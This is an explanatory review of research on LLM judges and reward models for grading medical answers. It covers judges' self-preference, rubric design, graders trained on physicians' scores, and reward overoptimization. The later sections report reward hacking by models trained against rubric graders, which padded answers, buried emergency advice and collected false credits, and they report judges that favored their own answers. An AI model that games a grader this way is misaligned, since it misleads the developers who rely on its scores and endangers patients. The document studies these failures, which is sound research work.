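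The team measured bias by comparing each judge's verdicts on its own answers with the verdicts of judges from other model families on the same answers. Four of the five judges were more lenient toward their own answers, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, was 4.4 points stricter. Judges also favored answers from a related model in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

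Every judge graded the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain these gaps. General leniency could, because a judge that passes too many answers from every model would show the same gap. The gaps are also measured against the other judges, which may have been too strict. The team could check both possibilities against the physician consensus it has for 98% of the answers.

If the judges did favor their own answers, a shared mistake is a more likely reason than recognition of their own writing, since a single medical term has almost no style. A model that fills a gap with the wrong term because it treats that term as correct may do so again when it grades the answer. Li and colleagues warn that, for clinical text in general, a GPT judge may miss errors that GPT models systematically fail to recognize. Hiding the author's name would not prevent such mistakes.

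Graders were instructed to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, but the judges rarely did. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall, and two of the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. The two smallest models abstained most (6.4% and 4.2%), but they did not consistently abstain more on harder questions.

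A hospital therefore can't assume that a judge will pass difficult answers to a physician just because its prompt allows it to abstain. The judges ran with little or no reasoning, and the instructions were about expertise rather than the chance of being wrong, so a different setup might lead to more useful abstentions. Philipp and colleagues did not test whether graders abstained on the answers they would have graded incorrectly.

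### Conflicting findings on self-preference

Results from larger models have been less consistent than those from the German study. In the OpenEvidence study, GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, while the physicians ranked it last. A preference for longer answers can't explain this, because GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons.

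Buckley and colleagues found no systematic tendency for GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 to favor its own answers. Each model answered the cases from four GRAND-ROUNDS tasks and then graded all three models' answers with the original rubrics. The test covered 143 of the NEJM conferences but only six Landmark cases, so it could have missed a modest bias on the smaller tasks.

In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with two medical models from John Snow Labs, where several of the researchers work. Physicians preferred the smaller John Snow Labs model for the factuality of its summaries 47% of the time, and GPT-4o 25% of the time. When GPT-4o ranked the same kinds of output, its ratings differed considerably from the physicians'. The team suggested that GPT-4o had recognized its own answers and favored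 them.

CLEVER is weak evidence for that explanation. The team did not test whether GPT-4o could recognize its own answers, and another passage in the article describes GPT-4o as preferring the company's small model, which would be the opposite of self-preference. The prompt also stressed conciseness, and the company had trained its models to be concise. The physicians barely agreed with one another on factuality (the intraclass correlation for a single rater was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the version), so even an unbiased judge would have differed from them.

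| Judge | How it graded | Standard of comparison | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Chose between two answers, without a rubric | Physicians | Strong |
| GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | Scored answers with a rubric | One another | No systematic effect |
| GPT-4o | Ranked several answers | Physicians | Suspected |
| Five smaller models (German study) | Marked each answer correct or incorrect | Judges from other families | In four of five |

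### Can the grading format explain the conflict?

The strongest effect in the table comes from a direct choice between two answers, and the clearest negative result comes from scoring with a rubric. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether the format makes a difference. They first measured how often a judge rated an answer more favorably than it deserved, and then calculated

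self-preference ratio = rate for the judge's own answers / average rate for unrelated models' answers

If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient toward all models, including itself, has a ratio of 1, so this measure avoids the ambiguity in the German study.

Pombal and colleagues compared judging formats on IFEval, a non-medical test of simple instructions such as "no commas". A program can check whether an answer follows them, so the correct verdict is known. Self-preference was significantly worse when judges chose between two answers than when they used a rubric or gave a single overall score. The team suggests that judges recognize their own answer more easily when it appears beside another model's. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024)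 had already linked self-preference to this kind of recognition.

Format could therefore account for part of the conflict, but rubrics don't remove self-preference. On HealthBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and overestimated its own score by about four points. Self-preference shifted some models' scores by as much as ten points. Other judges showed no bias or the opposite one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.93, which is not clearly different from 1, and Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.71, was harder on itself than on others. The choice of judge thus matters at least as much as the format. (The standard for the HealthBench figures was a majority vote of five LLM judges, so they don't show how far GPT-5 departed from physicians.)

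The content of the rubric may also affect how much a judge favors its own responses. On HealthBench, this self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger for criteria that take points away. Much of the GRAND-ROUNDS scoring depends on whether a response names the right diagnosis, which leaves a judge less room to favor itself. This could explain why GPT-5 showed self-preference on HealthBench but not in GRAND-ROUNDS, even though it used a rubric in both.

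The IFEval comparison covered only open-weight judges, and nobody in these studies had one judge grade the same clinical answers in both formats. A researcher could write rubrics for the questions in the OpenEvidence study and have GPT-5.5 use them to regrade the answers. If its preference for its own answers disappeared, the original format would be the likely cause of that preference.

### High scores for shortened cases

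A grader can also apply a rubric as intended and still give a misleading score because the rubric rewards the wrong thing. Buckley and colleagues found signs of this when they showed GPT-5 only the opening of each clinical case, added text step by step, and had PrecepTron grade the response at every step. They used 50 NEJM conferences published from 2025 onward, after GPT-5's training data ended, so that the model could not have memorized the answers.

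A typical case in this series is about 1,080 words long. Given 50 or fewer tokens, or about 40 words, GPT-5 received credit on 42% of the cases (21) if the correct diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten. That fell to 14% (seven) for a list of three and 12% (six) for a single diagnosis. The grader was the same throughout, so the drop comes from the rule about how many guesses earn credit.

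One case began with a 53-year-old man with severe heart failure and a bulge at the tip of the left ventricle. GPT-5 listed Chagas disease, the correct diagnosis, second, behind damage from a heart attack. The list earned full credit, but a rule that counted only the first diagnosis would have given it none. In another case, GPT-5 correctly put a rare autoimmune encephalitis first after reading only that a 19-year-old woman was admitted to the hospital. Without any symptoms, it must have guessed from her age and sex, and perhaps from the kinds of cases the journal tends to publish.

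The other rubrics were just as easy to satisfy. GPT-5 reached at least 80% of the maximum score on all four Landmark cases within 50 tokens, although in three of them the correct diagnosis was not among the three it listed. That rubric also gives points for well-argued reasoning. On the management cases, GPT-5 reached 80% on four of five questions within 50 tokens, and on three of them within ten. The questions supplied much of the information it needed. For example, one question was whether to drain fluid from a patient's abdomen and chest, when GPT-5 had been told only that she was 50 and had alcoholic cirrhosis.

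These scores are little evidence of whether a model can use the rest of a case, which a physician would use to rule out the obvious explanations. Replacing the automated grader with physicians who followed the same rubrics would not fix this. Buckley and colleagues recommend releasing information in stages and giving credit when a model revises its opinion appropriately.

The grader may still have given some undeserved credit. A 70-year-old woman with a racing heart turned out to have a hole between the esophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. GPT-5 had listed only common causes of an abnormal rhythm, yet PrecepTron gave the list full marks. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment and suggest that PrecepTron may have learned leniency from the physicians whose scores it was trained on. A physician could check the 21 credited lists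 in an afternoon to find out how many others are like this one.

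## Training graders on physicians' scores

PrecepTron, the grader in that experiment, is a language model that Buckley and colleagues trained on physicians' scores. This kind of training can correct a grader that is too harsh or too lenient. It helps much less when a grader lacks medical knowledge or facts about the patient, and it passes on the physicians' mistakes along with their judgment.

### What training can and cannot repair

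Training can correct a grader that is too harsh by a constant amount, which may have been GPT-5's main fault on the Landmark cases. It can also correct a grader that uses too little of the scale, for example by giving nearly every answer 7 or 8 out of 10 when physicians' scores range from 3 to 10. In both cases the grader already puts the answers in roughly the right order and only has to learn which scores physicians would give them.

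No such adjustment helps if the grader can't tell two answers apart. Suppose it gives both 11 points, while physicians give the first 14 and the second 8 because the second recommends a drug that interacts with the patient's other medicines. Training could teach the grader that interactions matter, but it can't learn which drugs interact from a few dozen examples.

Training averages out much of the random error in physicians' scores, but not the errors the physicians share. If all the physicians follow an outdated guideline, the trained grader will mark down answers that follow the new one, and a test against the same physicians will count this as agreement.

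Missing information also limits how closely a grader can match physicians' scores. If physicians can see each patient's kidney function and reject 30% of otherwise similar answers because the dose is too high for that patient, a grader that sees only the question and answer can't tell which 30% to reject. It will do best by passing them all, and it will be wrong 30% of the time no matter how many examples it learns from.

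Questions or answers may also be unlike any in a trained grader's training data, a problem known as distribution shift. Only a test on the new material can show whether the grader still works well.

### How PrecepTron learned to grade

Buckley and colleagues started with Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction, called an adapter. For each table of parameters W, the corrected version is

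W′ = W + s · B · A

where s is a fixed scaling factor, B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million entries. At rank 16, the setting that the team used, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they have only 160,000 entries. The team suspects that this small correction and a short training run kept the model from memorizing its few examples.

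Each rubric had its own adapter, so the NEJM conferences and the emergency cases shared one because both use the Bond scale. The team divided the data by case, so no case appeared in both training and testing. For tasks with at least ten cases, it used 20% of the cases for training. For the Landmark and management tasks, it used two cases each. This gave between 2 and 46 training cases per task. The team trained the model to produce the physicians' score from the same prompt it would later receive as a judge. PrecepTron writes its score as text, so it is a fine-tuned LLM judge, not a reward model.

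The table gives agreement with physicians on the held-out cases, with quadratic-weighted κ in brackets.

| Task | Qwen3-32B before training | PrecepTron | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM conferences | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 92% (0.68) |
| Landmark cases | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Management cases | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 95% (0.90) |
| NEJM Healer | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 77% (0.83) |
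| Emergency cases | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 88% (0.66) |

Agreement rose on all five tasks and reached the physicians' level on three. The Landmark result is the best evidence of what the training fixed. That adapter was trained on 93 responses to only two cases, which can't have taught it the medicine in the other four, so it probably learned how these physicians apply the rubric.

PrecepTron's advantage over larger untrained models is less clear. Its agreement averaged 81% across the five tasks, compared with 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent of the untrained judges. PrecepTron had a higher κ than the best untrained judge only on the NEJM conferences, and it tied with Gemini on the Landmark cases. On the management cases, even the untrained Qwen3.5-9B had a higher κ than PrecepTron (0.83 against 0.78). But PrecepTron can run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor inside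 a hospital.

On the emergency cases, κ fell although agreement rose. This can happen because quadratic-weighted κ squares each error. Suppose a grader is two points off on 13 of 100 answers and exactly right on the rest. Its squared errors total 13 × 4 = 52. If training reduces the number of errors to nine but each is now three points off, the total rises to 9 × 9 = 81. PrecepTron may likewise have made fewer but larger errors after training.

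The drop in κ recurred across four versions of the recipe. The team ran each version three times, and the average κ on the emergency cases was always between 0.62 and 0.64. The shared adapter might be responsible. Physicians gave higher scores on the NEJM conferences than on the emergency cases, so a model trained on both together may score the emergency cases too high.

### Rebalancing the scores

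If physicians give high scores to most of the training answers, a model can do well in training by always guessing high. To prevent this, Buckley and colleagues grouped the training examples by whether their scores fell in the bottom, middle or top third of the scale. They then repeated examples from the smaller groups until each group matched the largest or reached five times its original size. For example, with 60 high scores, 20 middling ones and 5 low ones, the middle group would grow to 60 and the low group to 25.

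On NEJM Healer, rebalancing raised the average κ over three runs from 0.51 to 0.72, but it raised percentage agreement only from 77% to 79%. A developer who looked only at percentage agreement would have missed how low κ was without rebalancing. The released version of PrecepTron reached a κ of 0.80 on this task, above the three-run average, so someone who repeated the recipe would probably get a somewhat lower κ.

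On the other four tasks, rebalancing changed κ by no more than 0.02. On three of them (the NEJM conferences, the Landmark cases and the emergency cases), agreement was two to four points higher without it. Rebalancing therefore seems more useful as protection against a particular failure than as a general improvement.

A grader trained on physicians' scores still needs bad answers in its training set. Buckley and colleagues advise developers to collect about 50 to 100 scored responses from weak and strong models, and from people where relevant, to cover the whole scale. They also recommend having at least two physicians score each response, to measure how far the physicians agree.

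### Examples in the prompt

Putting a few physician-graded examples in the prompt takes less compute than training a grader. Buckley and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B five such examples. Its agreement with the physicians improved on some tasks but fell from 76% to 67% on NEJM Healer. They also tried GEPA, a program that writes and tests up to 15 prompts and keeps the one that produces scores closest to the physicians'. With GEPA, agreement on the management cases fell from 72% to 63%.

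These results apply to one open model, and annotated examples did help the GPT-4o judge that Genovese and colleagues describe. Five examples may show a model what a good answer looks like but not how physicians choose between neighboring scores.

### Whose standard the grader learns

Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to regrade five published studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. Its scores reproduced the studies' main findings. In one study of emergency cases, for example, diagnostic accuracy rose between triage and admission, and OpenAI's o1 model did about as well as internal medicine physicians.

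These are system-level results, which can hold even when many individual answers are graded wrongly. PrecepTron was also trained on scores from these studies, so its grades aren't an independent check on the original physicians. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the model inherits each panel's preferences and biases, and that the small training sets may leave out unusual cases.

Learning one panel's preferences could be useful for comparing groups of physicians. Researchers could train one adapter on generalists' scores and another on specialists', then have both grade the same thousands of answers. The comparison would show where the two groups' standards differ, but not which group is right.

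### Record summaries at a Wisconsin hospital system

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested both prompted and trained judges on summaries of patients' records. Seven physicians had scored 200 summaries on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organization. The team used 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing.

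Other papers often cite this study for an intraclass correlation of 0.818 between the judge and the physicians. That figure belongs to an untrained judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, with five examples in its prompt. The trained judges did worse:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.733 | 0.746 |

The team trained each model in two stages. The first trained it to reproduce the physicians' scores. The second, called direct preference optimization, used pairs of score sheets, one with the physicians' median scores and one with every score a point higher, and trained the model to favor the first. The team designed this stage to discourage leniency.

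Training on physicians' scores had mixed results. Llama's scores were typically two points too low after the first stage and matched the physicians' after the second. Mixtral's were typically one point too high before training and still one point too high after both stages. Mixtral's training used a much smaller step size than Llama's (a thousandth as large in the first stage), so its parameters may hardly have changed. Training can correct a grader's severity, but it doesn't always, so it is worth checking the scores afterward.

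Mixtral could have a correlation of 0.746 and still be a point too lenient because Croxford and colleagues used a version of the intraclass correlation that measures consistency, which would not change if a point were added to every score. They also compared the median score from seven physicians with the median from seven runs of the judge, which removes much of the random error on both sides. Krippendorff's α, another measure of agreement, was 0.677 for the same o3-mini scores.

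In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) cite the 0.818 as an example of a pooled figure and warn that such figures can hide failures on individual criteria. They tested six untrained judges on German clinical texts. On summaries of clinical reports, some judges agreed with the experts about usefulness and organization as closely as the experts agreed with one another. On conciseness, every judge was off by more than a point on average.

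Croxford and colleagues' results don't prove that prompting is generally better than training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a larger but older one, and compared them with o3-mini, a newer reasoning model that they didn't train on the physicians' scores. They also note that their judges would need separate validation before anyone used them to grade answers to medical questions.

### Training on planted errors

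Physicians' scores are scarce, so some developers train graders without them. Li and colleagues describe a small Llama judge trained on safety labels produced by GPT-4o mini. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate method, MedVAL. Physicians helped define its four levels of risk, from "no risk" to "high risk", but did not label any training examples.

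The method works in three steps. GPT-4o writes a clean text, such as an answer to a question about a medicine, and a second version with errors of a chosen severity δ (0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1). GPT-4o then reads both and estimates how faulty each one is. If its estimates are c for the clean version and p for the faulty one, the example's consistency score is

score = 1 − [c² + (p − δ)² + (p − c − δ)²] / 6

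Examples that score at least 0.9 go into the training set, and a model learns to reproduce GPT-4o's estimates.

The filter is fairly tolerant. If GPT-4o planted an error of severity 0.67 but rated it 0.33, and rated the clean text 0, the score is 0.96 and the example stays in. If it planted an error of severity 1 and rated it 0.33, the score is 0.85 and the example drops out. The filter can catch errors that GPT-4o failed to insert properly or to recognize later, but not cases where GPT-4o makes the same mistake when planting the error and when rating it.

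To test the trained models, 12 physicians graded 840 texts from six tasks. The table gives the share of unsafe texts that each model flagged and the share of safe texts that it passed.

| Model | Unsafe flagged, before | Unsafe flagged, after | Safe passed, before | Safe passed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.6% | 91.9% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 78.8% | 65.1% | 78.6% |
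| Qwen3-4B | 85.8% | 83.9% | 64.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.4% | 84.8% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 79.2% | 86.1% | 90.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini improved on both counts, so they became better at telling safe texts from unsafe ones. GPT-4o only became more lenient, passing more of both the safe and the unsafe texts, and the average of its two rates stayed at about 85%. This is unsurprising, since GPT-4o was trained on its own estimates. Training would have made it a worse safeguard for a hospital that wanted to stop unsafe texts, because the share it missed rose from 16.5% to 20.8%.

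Aali and colleagues report that the average F1 for separating safe from unsafe texts rose from 66% to 83%. Most of that gain comes from Llama 3.2 3B, which had classified nearly every text as safe before training. Without that model, the average rises from about 79% to 83%.

The test also resembled the training because the texts that physicians graded came from models given the same instructions to insert errors, although the models made other errors as well. A grader that has learned to recognize inserted errors may do worse on the mistakes that a system makes without being told to.

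### Medical reward models

Developers of medical reward models have also relied heavily on substitutes for clinicians' preferences. *MedGR²* (2025) describes a reward model that gives each answer about a medical image a single score. In the training data, a radiologist's original report gets 10 points, a copy with some words replaced by synonyms gets 6, and a copy with phrases deleted at random gets 0. Radiologists didn't judge the copies. Synonyms often preserve the medical meaning, so the four-point penalty may partly teach the model to prefer radiologists' usual wording.

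ClinRM, from *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), was trained on 18,569 questions and answers. It scores a psychiatric answer on several criteria, and a program adds up the scores. It is given the reference answer while grading, which helps it spot factual errors but makes it unsuitable for live questions that nobody has answered yet. The reward model from *MedGUIDE* did learn from experts' scores, but it rates exam questions, not answers.

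None of these is a reward model trained on clinicians' preferences between free-text answers. No published example has turned up, although companies may have private ones. Such a model would need checks for safety as well as preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) argues that choices between two answers are a poor proxy for clinical safety. The physicians in the OpenEvidence study also tended to prefer the longer answer.

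Benchmarks for medical reward models are also recent. *Med-RewardBench* covers images from 13 organs and eight hospital departments, but only general practitioners set its standard. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests process reward models, which grade medical reasoning step by step and could show where an answer went wrong.

In one category of that benchmark, a medical process reward model called Med-PRM scored 55.0 overall, and four medical language models that had only received a prompt scored between 54.0 and 56.5. Med-PRM was right on 40% of the steps that the benchmark labels positive and 80% of those it labels negative, while the prompted models were right on 69% to 75% of the positive steps and 38% to 42% of the negative ones. The average of the two rates is about 60% for Med-PRM and 54% to 57% for the prompted models, compared with 50% for guessing. Med-PRM was thus slightly better at telling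 the steps apart, but the main difference was that it tended to label steps negative, while the prompted models tended to label them positive.

### Unfamiliar questions

In PrecepTron's tests, each adapter graded responses to new cases from the same studies as its training data, using the same rubric. Nobody has shown that the Landmark adapter could grade management cases, or that any of the adapters could grade answers to a patient's question about a rash. Buckley and colleagues warn developers not to rely on validation done on somebody else's task.

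A high test average can hide a grader's weakness on unfamiliar questions if they are rare in the test and common in use. Suppose a trained grader agrees with physicians on 90% of familiar questions and 70% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of the test questions are unfamiliar, overall agreement is 89%. In a clinic where 40% are unfamiliar, agreement falls to 82%, and most of the errors are on unfamiliar questions.

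Training on one task can help on another. Croxford and colleagues also tested their judges on grading lists of patients' active problems from a different hospital's records. Mixtral's intraclass correlation on this task rose from 0.596 to 0.666 after both stages of training on the Wisconsin summaries, although it had no training on the task itself. The gain was larger than on the Wisconsin summaries, but the test had only 31 problem lists and the confidence intervals overlap.

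MedVAL's results on new tasks varied more. The models trained on medication questions, patients' queries and radiology reports, and half of the test tasks were new to them. GPT-4o's F1 for choosing among the four risk levels rose slightly on all three new tasks. Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.552 to 0.490 on notes from doctor-patient conversations, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.427 to 0.386 on Spanish translations. GPT-4o mini also got worse on summaries of patients' queries, which it had trained on, so unfamiliarity can't explain every decline.

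A correction for severity may not carry over from one kind of summary to another, even when the criterion and the language stay the same. In the audit by Pakull and colleagues, the six judges' conciseness scores were off by 1.05 to 1.40 points for report summaries but by 0.31 to 0.65 points for nursing summaries.

Similarly, high accuracy on one collection of answers does not guarantee that a general-purpose reward model will be as accurate on another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes RewardBench, once the standard test, as nearly saturated and notes that it contains artifacts that could bias the results. On two harder benchmarks, the best reward models at the time reached only 70.1% and 64.3%, though newer models may do better.

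A trained grader can also become outdated as models and medical standards change. Training data from 2024 models may include few of the errors that current models make, and the physicians' scores reflect the medical standards in place when they gave them. Developers would need to collect new physician scores regularly to detect either problem.

Among these studies, MedVAL's medication task comes closest to testing a trained grader on real questions. The questions came from consumers, and two internists graded the 135 test answers. Training raised the F1 for choosing among the four risk levels from 0.357 to 0.557 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.598 to 0.695 for GPT-4o. But the models that wrote the answers were told to insert errors, and the graders were trained on GPT-4o's labels. The Mayo Clinic judge graded live messages from patients, but Collaco and colleagues adapted it by refining its prompt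 on simulated questions.

No published study seems to have tested a reward model or judge trained on physicians' scores against specialists who graded answers to live clinical queries. As a first attempt, researchers could use the public data from the OpenEvidence study to train a reward model on the physicians' comparisons from 25 of the 30 specialties and test it on the other five. The result would be rough, because there are only 1,156 comparisons and agreement among the physicians was low, but it would measure how well a grader works in specialties missing from its training.

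## What happens when answers are chosen to please the grader

In most of the studies so far, the grader had no influence on the answers it graded. It does have influence when developers use it to pick which answer a user sees or to train the model that writes the answers. A grader that agrees well with experts on ordinary answers can do much worse in these roles, because selection and training favor the answers it overrates.

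### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to the same question, a grader scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error:

score = quality + error

Quality and error are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71, close to the median of 0.69 in the studies that Li and colleagues collected, so this imaginary grader is about as good as a typical real one.

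The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of five scores averages 1.163 × 1.41 = 1.64. To find the quality behind that score, we can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove for this kind of model. With both means at 0, it is

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

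Both variances are 1, so the expected quality is half of 1.64, or 0.82. The other half of the apparent gain is error.

| Answers to choose from | Best answer's score | Its true quality | Quality with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With a more accurate grader, more of the gain in score is a gain in true quality. If the grader's error had a variance of 0.25, the highest-scoring of five answers would have an average score of 1.30 and an average true quality of 1.04.

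In this simple case, selection always helps, but a developer who reported the winning scores would claim twice the real improvement. Rescoring the chosen answers with a second grader whose errors were unrelated to the first one's would remove this bias.

### How training finds rare errors

True quality can fall if the grader makes its largest errors on unusual answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 lists every conceivable diagnosis, and the grader gives such lists top marks although they are useless. A validation study of 500 random answers has a 61% chance of containing no such list, so the grader could easily pass. Best-of-five selection would rarely pick such a list, because only 0.5% of questions would have one among their five answers.

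Reinforcement learning is riskier. The model writes several answers to each question, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The process then repeats with new answers. If each round doubled the frequency of the useless lists, they would make up more than half of all answers after nine rounds.

Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout a reward model's training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Training another model to score well on it can then make answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

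### A 2022 experiment with a stand-in for people

Measuring this effect with people would take a great many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then either selected answers that a smaller model scored highly or trained a model to produce such answers, and scored the results with the large reward model.

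The true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n selection, the true score followed the curve

true score = d · (α − β · d)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would ordinarily write. α is the initial rate of gain, and β describes how quickly the grader's errors eat into it. The true score peaks at d = α / 2β and is back where it started at d = α / β. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces the d inside the brackets.

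The distance for best-of-n, d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n), grows very slowly with n. It is 0.90 for five answers and 3.16 for 60,000, the largest number the team tried. This is one reason to expect little harm from choosing among a handful of answers.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. By that standard, the 1,156 physician comparisons from the OpenEvidence study would be too few, although current models may need less data than the GPT-3 models of 2022.

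The experiment probably leaves out part of the problem in medicine, because the large model always gave the same verdict on the same pair, whereas physicians often disagree. Gao and colleagues also note that the design can't capture cases in which people's labels differ from what they really want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality with training methods that use no separate reward model, even after correcting for length. That study measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, so the judge was again a model.

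### Training medical models on rubric scores

Medical developers have since turned rubrics into training rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version from Scale AI, a training-data supplier. GPT-4o used reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o mini graded them against the criteria.

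The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. In a separate comparison, the HealthBench score was 34.8% with criteria written by people, 35.9% with machine-written criteria based on reference answers, and 32.0% with machine-written criteria produced without those answers.

GPT-4o mini supplied both the training rewards and the published test scores, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's errors would also have done well on the test. Physicians wrote the grading criteria, but we still don't know whether physicians would have liked the trained model's answers.

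*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter medical model whose training involved clinicians more directly. It trained on simulated patients, and a second model wrote the criteria for grading it. Clinicians had selected the example criteria for that second model and weighted each from −10 to 10. Baichuan-M2 scored above 32 on HealthBench Hard. At the time, GPT-5 was the only other model to have done so.

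The team also compared the generated criteria with experts' choices on 100 cases and found them 92.7% consistent. But GPT-4.1 made the comparison, and it counted two criteria as a match if they had the same purpose. The figure therefore shows that the generated criteria covered the right subjects, but it is little evidence that they required the right answers.

Testing a model on new questions may not reveal overoptimization if the test uses the same kind of rubric as the training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, trained models on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested them on the remaining 1,000. This prevents the models from memorizing the test, but padding that earns points in training will probably earn points in the test too.

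### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in a later Scale AI study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,519 medical questions, once with GPT-4o mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers.

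The team counted how many of the criteria that the training grader newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o mini as the training grader, the share of these false credits rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders tended to give credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or covered the right topic but not the specific point.

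An ordinary agreement study would have shown a much smaller difference between the two graders. On answers from older GPT-4 models, GPT-4o mini's F1 against medical experts was 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B's was 80.2. In training, GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B.

Training with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, raised the model's HealthBench score but did not solve the whole problem. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of questions, but when it judged the same answers without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were 2.8 times as long. On a seven-point scale, they gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

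Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics caused this, because 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something. A model can meet such criteria by adding facts, formatting and stock disclaimers, and it loses few points if some of the additions are wrong. HealthBench is similarly imbalanced, with 76.1% of its weight on inclusion.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that, after rubric training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters. The answer failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in text. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

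In the study, the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, the usual published figure, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on, which mostly concern whether the answer suits the user's situation, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

An experiment on the reward helps explain the fall. The team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and rewording an answer changed it by about one point. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by naming a few extra items, even if it dropped the most important recommendation.

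Physicians have confirmed neither these declines nor the earlier gains. LLM judges graded the trained models' answers in both 2026 studies, and the judges' instructions may have made the declines look larger. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, told their panel of judges to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The main judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians' HealthBench verdicts almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (an F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), but it did worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). Still, LLM judges from several companies preferred the untrained medical models, and no judge is needed to see that putting an emergency instruction 2,000 characters into an answer is a fault.

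### Changing how the points add up

The usual reward adds up the points for each criterion, so easy points can make up for a missed emergency. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping the criteria by stages of care, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if, for example, the answer would delay urgent care.

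The table compares this reward with simpler changes. Both scores are out of 100, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned both.

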